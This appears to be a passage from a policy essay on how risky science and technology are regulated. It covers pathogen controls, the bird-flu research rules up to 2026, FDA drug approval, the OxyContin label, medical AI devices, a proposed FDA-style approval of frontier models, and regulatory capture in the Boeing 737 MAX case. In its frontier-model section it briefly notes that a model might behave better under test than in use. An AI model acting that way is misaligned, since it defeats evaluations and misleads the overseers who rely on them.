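Congress debated several bills that would have covered everyone but passed none. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments, and a panel of residents, most of them not scientists, heard evidence for months. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that applied to every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded it. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the law seems not to have deterred companies much.

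### Biopreparat

Asilomar's organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling them, had opened for signature in 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. The treaty seemed to have dealt with the problem, but the Soviet Union, which had ratified it, was by then expanding what became the largest biological weapons programme in history.

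Much of that programme sat inside Biopreparat, which Soviet leaders founded around 1973. Its official purpose was to develop vaccines and medicines for civilians, and it did make some, but its institutes also did secret weapons research for the military. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said after he moved to the United States in 1992 that it had employed more than 30,000 people. No American agency in this history diverted biology to a hidden purpose on anything like that scale.

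The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, that belonged to the Defence Ministry, not to Biopreparat. At least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story to American scientists, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among those who found it plausible.

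President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause in 1992, thirteen years after the deaths. Meselson then took a team to the city to work out where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. The team published its findings in 1994.

Western governments learned about Biopreparat mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991 and saw enough to confirm their suspicions, but their hosts denied everything. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections after six years of negotiation. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The 1991 visits partly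 support that argument, but they also show that even a short visit can reveal a lot.

American courts, reporters and congressional committees eventually exposed the Tuskegee study and the Atomic Energy Commission's secrets. The Soviet Union had nobody who could do that, and the truth about Sverdlovsk came out only after the state collapsed.

### Listed pathogens and what the controls cost

American controls on access to dangerous microbes began after Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to buy three vials of plague bacteria by post in May 1995. Morse (2015), who helped to design the first rules at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes the case in *Pathogen Security*. The supplier became suspicious when Harris rang to complain about slow delivery. No law forbade him to own the bacteria, so prosecutors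 charged him with wire fraud. In April 1996 Congress required a list of dangerous agents, and a rule took effect in April 1997, 23 months after Harris placed his order. The rule required laboratories to register only if they sent or received a listed agent.

The gap became obvious in autumn 2001, when somebody posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax, and the CDC could supply only a partial one. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain groups from possessing the listed agents, and a second law, in June 2002, required every holder to register and submit staff to security checks. By the end of 2012 the government had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 sites.

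These laws were designed to keep outsiders away from pathogens. But in 2010 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's own laboratory who had killed himself in 2008, had sent the letters. A National Academies panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. From 2010 the government added stricter rules for the 13 most dangerous agents, including continuing checks on the people who handle them.

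Scientists complained that the controls were stifling research. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and compared the counts with US research funding for each. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not on the list.

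| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the control microbe also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole rise. After adjusting for that, the cost rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these increases are probably not due to the laws alone. Morse points out that the researchers did not adjust for the kind of work, and animal studies in high-security laboratories became more expensive over the period. Funding also jumped after 2001, and a sudden increase in funding usually produces less research per dollar because laboratories first have to hire people and put up buildings.

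The laws made research slower and more expensive, but Dias and colleagues found that the number of papers rose, more scientists and institutions joined the field, and collaboration widened, although many newcomers did not stay. In a later survey, 93.4 percent of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

The benefits of the rules are harder to measure. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, and no reports of theft. Only one loss proved real, a package that a shipping company destroyed by mistake. But nobody knows how many thefts would have happened without the rules, and a trained microbiologist can find many listed agents in nature. The system also missed a large failure at an Army laboratory in Utah, which for more than a decade sent out anthrax samples that it believed were dead. In 2015 a company in Maryland found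 live spores in one, and the Army eventually traced shipments to nearly 200 laboratories, though nobody fell ill.

### The bird-flu papers

The list controls who may hold a microbe but places few limits on what they may do with it. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a similar result. H5N1 seldom infects people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died.

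NIH had paid for both projects. In 2004 a National Academies committee had listed seven kinds of experiment that needed review before they began, but the government had never made such review compulsory. So the security review started only after both papers had gone to journals.

On 20 December 2011 the government announced that its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had advised publishing the main findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had no power to forbid publication, but the journals waited. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year.

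The board reversed itself on 30 March 2012, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and officials had briefed members on how the findings might help spot dangerous strains in the wild. The members had also learned that the government had no practical way of sharing the withheld details only with those who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a member who dissented, complained that the agenda and speakers had been chosen to produce this result. NIH, which ran the meeting, had funded the research and had a stake in seeing it published.

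When the board first gave its advice, nobody could have known whether the papers were dangerous, and withholding the details was a reasonable precaution. But the board's original plan depended on a system for restricted sharing that did not exist, and officials should have known that in December.

The government moved in stages toward checking research earlier. In March 2012 it told agencies to review some of the work they funded, and in February 2013, a month after the researchers' pause ended, it released further rules that Yandell described in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. On 17 October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up at NIH, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function studies (experiments that give a microbe new abilities) likely to make influenza or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses more dangerous.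 NIH halted about 20 projects and later let roughly half of them continue.

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department set up a panel to examine such proposals before NIH paid for them. By 2021 the panel had examined three projects. It reviewed only the proposals that funding agencies sent it, and NIH never sent it the grant for work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Those viruses were only distant relatives of the one that causes Covid-19, and nobody has established where the pandemic began. An agency that lets a foreign laboratory do risky work needs access to the laboratory's records, but the institute later refused to hand over its records of the NIH-funded work, as The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* recounts.

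### Three policies in two years

On 6 May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, to take effect a year later. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more experiments would need special review, though fewer than an earlier draft had proposed. The policy pleased people on both sides of the argument. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control, gave it an A minus, though he objected that the public would learn little about the research under review (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who worried that rules could block useful work, was also largely positive.

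On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 oversight policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered its replacement. His order suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and gave officials 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to write a new policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 28 July, almost eleven months after the deadline.

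| What happened | Date | Months since Fouchier's talk |
|---|---|---|
| Fouchier describes the ferret experiments | September 2011 | 0 |
| Board advises withholding details | December 2011 | 3 |
| Board reverses its advice | March 2012 | 6 |
| White House pauses funding | October 2014 | 37 |
| Review panel replaces the pause | December 2017 | 75 |
| Broader policy published | May 2024 | 152 |
| Trump orders a replacement | May 2025 | 164 |
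| Replacement published | July 2026 | 178 |

Forty projects that NIH suspended in 2025 remained on hold while officials drafted the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The projects stay suspended until agencies have issued their guidance and a new review body exists. The policy gives agencies 120 days for guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline was either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027.

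The new policy drops the old list of agents and covers any microbe or toxin. It bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society and is likely to produce one of seven results, such as making a microbe spread more easily, helping it evade immunity, or bringing back an extinct one. If a project only might do so, a single government body must review it first, ideally within 90 days. Researchers must certify their own assessments, and they or their university can lose federal funds for up to five years for breaking the rules. Purely computational work, including the design of new microbes with AI, remains allowed unless it involves a country or institution on a list of concern.

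Much depends on how reviewers interpret the word "could". A footnote lets them weigh the benefits for vaccines and drugs against possible harm, but the policy does not specify how much benefit would exempt a study from the ban. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying that the policy's application might "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought the policy was meant to scare people away from infectious-disease research altogether. The two are long-standing opponents, but both preferred the 2024 version.

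### Too much control or too little

Critics who think regulators have been too cautious have considerable evidence. Fears about gene-splicing faded within a few years, anthrax research became several times more expensive per paper, and the 2025 suspensions, meant for work on pandemic viruses, also covered tuberculosis studies. ASM (2026), the main American society of microbiologists, warned that the new policy could weaken the country's defences against outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that money for safer laboratories and better training would do more good than bans. Foreign partnerships have also suffered. By The Economist's count, NIH gave 38 percent fewer grants with a foreign component in 2025 and 2026 than in the three years before, largely because it closed the usual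 route for passing money abroad.

Others see hardly any control. The treaty has no inspectors, the American board could only advise, and the panel meant to catch the riskiest experiments examined three in about four years. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), writing for a campaign group in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the funding ban because it finally rules out work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. These critics also cite the influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977. It was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

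Both descriptions are accurate because they concern different research. American rules burden federally funded laboratories most, since these are easy to find and have grants to lose. The rules have often treated those laboratories' research on a slow, curable disease like research on pandemic flu. They have restricted research funded privately or by other governments much less. A needless review wastes months and money, while one escaped virus that spreads easily could kill millions. Strict review therefore makes much more sense for the small number of experiments that might create such a virus than for the rest.

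Extending the rules to more laboratories is harder than making them stricter. According to the 2026 policy, stopping privately funded work needs a new law. The policy calls for institutions that take federal money to report such work, but only encourages others to follow equivalent rules. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the 1976 guidelines with a policy for all hazardous biological agents. The new policy would apply to every laboratory at an institution that receives any NIH money, but a company that receives none could still ignore it, as it could ignore the guidelines in 1976.

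## Drug approval at the Food and Drug Administration

Companies that take no federal money can ignore the NIH's guidelines, but they still need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. The maker has to prove that the drug is safe and works. It tests the drug on animals, then on a few people to look for toxic effects, then on growing numbers of patients. It sends the results to the FDA, whose reviewers decide whether to approve the drug. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that the agency has traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials.

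This system, called pre-market approval, combines the power to require tests with the power to block a product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that each power strengthens the other. A drug company tests more thoroughly than it otherwise would because it cannot sell the drug without good results. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with the technology industry, where rich companies often treat fines as a routine expense.

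Pre-market approval is also the model that people most often propose for AI. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the Justice Department, argued that complex algorithms resemble drugs because buyers cannot judge their safety, their failures may be rare but grave, and lawsuits come too late. By May 2026 the idea had reached the White House. Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said future models that create security risks should be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The order that Trump signed in June made the review voluntary.

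### Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

Under a 1906 law, the FDA could act only against drugs already on sale. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, to make a syrup that children would swallow. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, reports that the company's laboratory checked the syrup's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors to recover the syrup, but could legally seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. In June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, Congress passed a law that required companies to submit evidence of safety and gave the FDA 60 days to object.

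In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was thin. She kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day review period. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children. The United States had 17 such births, according to *Certified Safe*. These happened partly because the 1938 law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors as an "experiment", with hardly any limits.

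In October 1962 Congress tightened the rules for drug trials, gave the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, and required companies to prove that a drug works. That last requirement became the most expensive part of the new law, but it would have made no difference to the disaster that led Congress to act. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide on safety grounds, under the old law.

### The cost of each mistake

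A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that does not work, so that patients suffer side effects for nothing, or by rejecting or delaying one that does. It is blamed more for the first error than the second, as Pearce complained of review boards, so a regulator that wants to avoid blame will lean towards delay, even when delay does more harm.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, estimated the harm per patient of approving a useless drug and of rejecting one that works, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Using American health statistics, they put the harm from a useless drug's side effects at 0.07. They put the harm of going without an effective drug at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which already has good treatments.

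Suppose that 10,000 people have a disease and that, after the trials, the regulator thinks a new drug has a 20 percent chance of working. The expected harm of approving it is 0.8 × 10,000 × 0.07 = 560. For pancreatic cancer, the expected harm of rejecting it is 0.2 × 10,000 × 0.71 = 1,420, so the regulator should approve. For prostate cancer, rejection costs only 0.2 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 100, so it should refuse. If *c*₁ is the harm from a useless drug and *c*₂ the harm from missing a good one, approval is the better choice when the chance that the drug works exceeds

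*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

This comes to 9 percent for pancreatic cancer and 58 percent for prostate cancer.

Trials usually have a fixed pass mark instead. The standard threshold of 2.5 percent means that a drug with no effect has a 1 in 40 chance of passing by luck. (It would pass two independent trials about once in 1,600 attempts.) Montazerhodjat and Lo looked for the threshold and the trial size that would do the least harm overall. They started from even odds that the drug works and minimised

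½ (*N c*₁ *α* + *n c*₁) + ½ (*N c*₂ *β* + *γ n N c*₂).

Here *N* is the number of patients with the disease, *n* the number in each half of the trial, *α* the chance of passing a useless drug, and *β* the chance of failing a good one. The term *n c*₁ is the harm to volunteers who take a useless drug during the trial. The last term is the harm to everybody who waits while the trial recruits. The value of *γ* is set so that recruiting 1,000 more volunteers for each half adds harm equal to 4 percent of the harm of never approving a good drug.

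| Disease | Harm from missing a good drug | Best trial size, per half | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

In the final version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the best threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the FDA is far too strict about the deadliest diseases and a little too lax about milder ones.

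The figures for deadly diseases probably overstate the case for approval. The model counts the whole harm of the disease as the loss from rejecting a drug that works, as though the drug would have cured everyone, but many new cancer drugs extend life by months. If a drug removed only a tenth of the harm of pancreatic cancer, the break-even chance would rise from 9 percent to about 50 percent. Even so, a single threshold for every disease is hard to defend.

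The FDA already relaxes its evidence requirements in other ways. Its accelerated approval programme accepts early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of evidence that patients live longer, which leaves more uncertainty about a drug's effects. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that entered the market this way between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took some safety action on 36 of them, mostly by adding warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons.

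### Did the 1962 law cost more than it saved?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law requiring companies to prove their drugs worked had kept useful drugs off the market. Companies had introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law, and fewer than half as many in the years after it. Sales of the older drugs had held up, which suggested to him that few of them were useless, since doctors would have stopped prescribing those that were. He estimated that the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

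His critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski and two colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effect. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. So regulation probably explains some of the American decline, but much of it had other causes.

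Peltzman's test for useless drugs also worked badly. After 1962 the FDA had outside experts review the drugs it had let onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of some 3,440 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years without noticing that they didn't work, which is easy to miss when patients often recover anyway.

### User fees and deadlines

By the 1980s patients as well as economists were complaining about delay. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay a fee with each application and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers. In return the agency set itself deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 percent of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs.

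Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs the agency approved in this period and later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. The second estimate excludes harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

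Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and co-author of the AI paper, studied the deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. Of the 313 drugs they examined, all approved between 1993 and 2004, the FDA had approved 97 within two months of a deadline. Of these 97, 14 percent later left the market for safety reasons or needed the agency's strongest warning, compared with 3 percent of the rest. Carpenter conceded that he could not show the FDA had rushed any single drug. He thought Congress should rely less on deadlines and pay for more staff.

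The FDA replied that its own records of approval times differed from Carpenter's. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready". *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that decisions cluster just before deadlines. Nardinelli, who worked for the FDA, and coauthors Schick and Lanthier disputed the paper's findings on safety in *Time Enough for Safety*.

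A separate group led by Nicholas Downing then examined the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) reports that 32 percent of these products later had a safety problem serious enough to prompt a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety notice. Those approved near a deadline had problems 1.9 times as often as others, but those that were approved in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest.

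So quick reviews are not dangerous in themselves. Reviewers can probably finish early when the evidence is clear, while reviews of doubtful drugs continue until the deadline forces a decision. That would produce the same pattern even if nobody rushed. But a deadline does matter if it makes reviewers approve a drug before they are ready to, and these studies cannot rule that out.

Some problems are bound to appear after approval. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 74 percent chance of missing it. The FDA therefore often asks companies for more studies after approval, but companies are slow to complete them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised studies five years later. Fewer than 2 percent of the FDA's approvals between 1950 and 2011 ended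 in withdrawal, by one count in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*.

User fees also raise the question of capture. They paid for about half of the FDA's spending on new drug reviews in 2008 and pay for more now. A company owes the fee even if the FDA rejects its drug, so the agency does not earn more by approving. But Congress must renew the fees every five years, and the FDA first negotiates its performance goals with the industry, which gives companies a regular say in how the agency works. Individual decisions show some evidence of independence. The agency usually follows its outside advisory committees, and when it disagrees with them it is generally more cautious, according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*.

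### The OxyContin label

In December 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, made by Purdue Pharma. Its label claimed that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue had run no study to test this. The theory was that addicts want a quick rush, which a tablet that works over 12 hours does not give. But anyone could crush the tablet and get the whole dose at once, and the same label warned patients that doing so could kill them.

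The wording left out who held the belief and on what evidence. In a variant of Wagner's "science charade", the FDA had presented a guess as a scientific finding. This was commercially valuable because Purdue's sales staff could tell doctors, with the agency's apparent backing, that OxyContin was safer than other opioids. Sales grew from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000.

Curtis Wright, the medical officer who led the FDA's review, had been sceptical in other respects, finding that OxyContin had no significant advantage over ordinary oxycodone except that patients took it less often. Within a few years of the approval he was working for Purdue, with a first-year package of nearly $400,000. Accounts differ on who wrote the sentence about abuse, and nobody has proved that Wright traded it for the job. But the case shows why it is a problem for staff to move to companies they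 reviewed, even without a bribe, because outsiders can no longer tell whether an official's mistake was honest.

The FDA removed the sentence and added its strongest warning in July 2001, 67 months after approval. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to marketing the drug as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. The affiliate and three executives agreed to pay about $635 million. The label was only one cause of the opioid epidemic, but the marketing it supported did great damage. Economists later found that overdose deaths grew much more slowly in five states that required doctors to use triplicate forms to prescribe strong opioids, where Purdue had promoted OxyContin less.

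### Medical software that changes

A pill stays the same after approval, but a company can retrain an AI program every month. The FDA faces this problem with medical devices, which include software that looks for tumours in scans. Until recently, a company had to apply again if it changed such a program in a way that might affect safety. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes when it approves the device.

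Suppose a company that sells software for detecting lung tumours wants to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. Its plan would describe the data, the tests and the minimum accuracy required of each new version, and assess what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release any version that passes those tests without a new application. Any change outside the plan still needs one. This is an unusually good answer to the pacing problem because the agency does its checking before the technology changes.

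*Certified Safe* counted more than 800 AI-enabled devices with FDA authorisation in May 2024, and the agency's list had passed 1,200 by mid-2025. Most of them analyse medical images. Nearly all reached the market by a lighter route than new drugs take, in which the maker shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. These devices therefore don't show that drug-style approval works for AI.

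In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, Price proposed going further by having developers disclose how they built their algorithms, so that hospitals and insurers could join the FDA in checking them in use.

### An FDA for frontier models

The tumour program has one job, and doctors can eventually find out whether it was right. A frontier model has no single intended use, and the same model may help a student with chemistry, write a company's software and look for weaknesses in a bank's network. Under Tutt's proposal, a regulator would have approved algorithms as safe and effective "for their intended use", with safeguards against misuse. That suited the driving and diagnostic systems he had in mind in 2017, but it gives a regulator little to test in a model with so many uses.

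AI also lacks an agreed endpoint, which in a drug trial is the outcome measured, such as death or a heart attack. Doctors know most of the ways a drug can hurt people, and companies have standard tests for damage to the liver or the heart. For AI the main method is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but they can look only for dangers they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the tests that regulators ran on American financial firms before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model might also behave better under test than in use. After the government's first reviews of new models in 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release".

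It can be unclear what the regulator has approved. Other people can retrain a model or connect it to tools that give it new abilities, so evidence about the original may not apply to the version people use. Unlike an abandoned drug, an unreleased model can still do harm, because someone can steal it or its developer can use it inside the company. *Certified Safe* would therefore require developers to get permission before training any model above a threshold of computing power. Such thresholds have the weakness Ball identified, and the proposal itself lists reliable tests among the problems still to solve.

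Approval could still work for narrower risks. Hassett was talking about models that create security vulnerabilities, and testers can see whether a model has broken into a computer network. The few companies that build frontier models also use so much computing power in training that a regulator could probably detect it. But even with a good test of hacking ability, the acceptable level would depend on who gets the model and how well others can defend themselves.

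Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with lighter rules could close some of these gaps. The drug system took most of a century to develop, and pharmacologists and statisticians had to invent much of what it depends on. But Carpenter and Ezell, like Parson, accept that learning from mistakes works only if the early ones are small enough to recover from. The FDA's powers grew after disasters that killed or disabled many people, but each disaster ended when companies stopped selling the drug.

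## Industry influence: the Boeing 737 MAX and the making of AI rules

The FDA reviewer of OxyContin who later worked for its maker looks like a captured official, but nobody has proved that he was one. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that most charges of capture likewise give grounds for suspicion but not proof. They compare this to a murder inquiry in which a son quarrelled with his father a few days before the father was killed. The police should investigate the son, but no court should convict him because of the quarrel.

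In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, arguing that the commission would come to take the railways' view as it got older. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that the railways captured their regulator.

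Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, in a form that other people can dispute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry deliberately acted to cause the move, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Stigler thought one could infer a law's purpose from who gained from it. Under Carpenter and Moss's stricter standard, gains and motives are not enough, because an industry can also profit from a regulator's mistake. The case they find closest to meeting it is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which American airlines could enter the market until Congress abolished it, but even there they find the third part of the standard hard to prove. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture.

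They also treat capture as a matter of degree. In weak capture, the industry makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulator were scrapped or replaced. They distinguish the capture that Stigler described, in which firms obtain rules that keep out rivals, from "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. If the capture is corrosive, abolishing the agency, as critics often propose, gives the industry more of what it wanted.

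### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new type of aircraft before American airlines can carry passengers in it. It has never had enough staff to check every part, so it has long delegated some of the approvals to engineers in the industry. The FAA used to appoint many of these engineers itself and deal with them directly. From 2009, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing chose them, and they reported to Boeing managers.

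About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a little over 40 people. When Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, 39 percent of those who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. (Some AI companies have recently tried something like the reverse, with outside evaluators working inside the company as embedded assessors.)

There are good reasons for delegation. The people who design a system usually understand it best, and the FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. U.S. airlines also became extremely safe under this system, with no crash killing more than one passenger between February 2009 and January 2025.

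### How Boeing described the software

The 737 MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

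Boeing had commercial reasons to make MCAS, the MAX's flight-control software, look like a minor change. It was selling the MAX on the promise that pilots of older 737s would need only a short computer course. If the FAA had insisted on simulator training, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million for each plane. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and training, so they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. One of the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA agreed to the plan.

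The original MCAS could act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. From then on, a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air could set it off. It could also act again after the pilots had corrected it.

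The safety assessment Boeing had sent the FAA still described the weaker version of MCAS. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. Hours after Boeing approved the new design, its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, and it certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

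In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers withheld information from him as well.

### Two crashes

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes both accidents. On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded some of the warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20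 times as they tried to raise it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA responded nine days later with an emergency directive reminding pilots how to deal with a stabiliser that moves on its own. In December its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off for the same reason, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA did so on 13 March, after most other regulators.

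By December 2018 the FAA knew that the danger was serious but bet that pilots would cope until the fix was ready, so a lack of official knowledge was not the main cause of the delay.

### Captured, deceived or short of staff

The committee called the FAA's oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". Its Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee dismissed it as partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The charge is worth checking against Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture.

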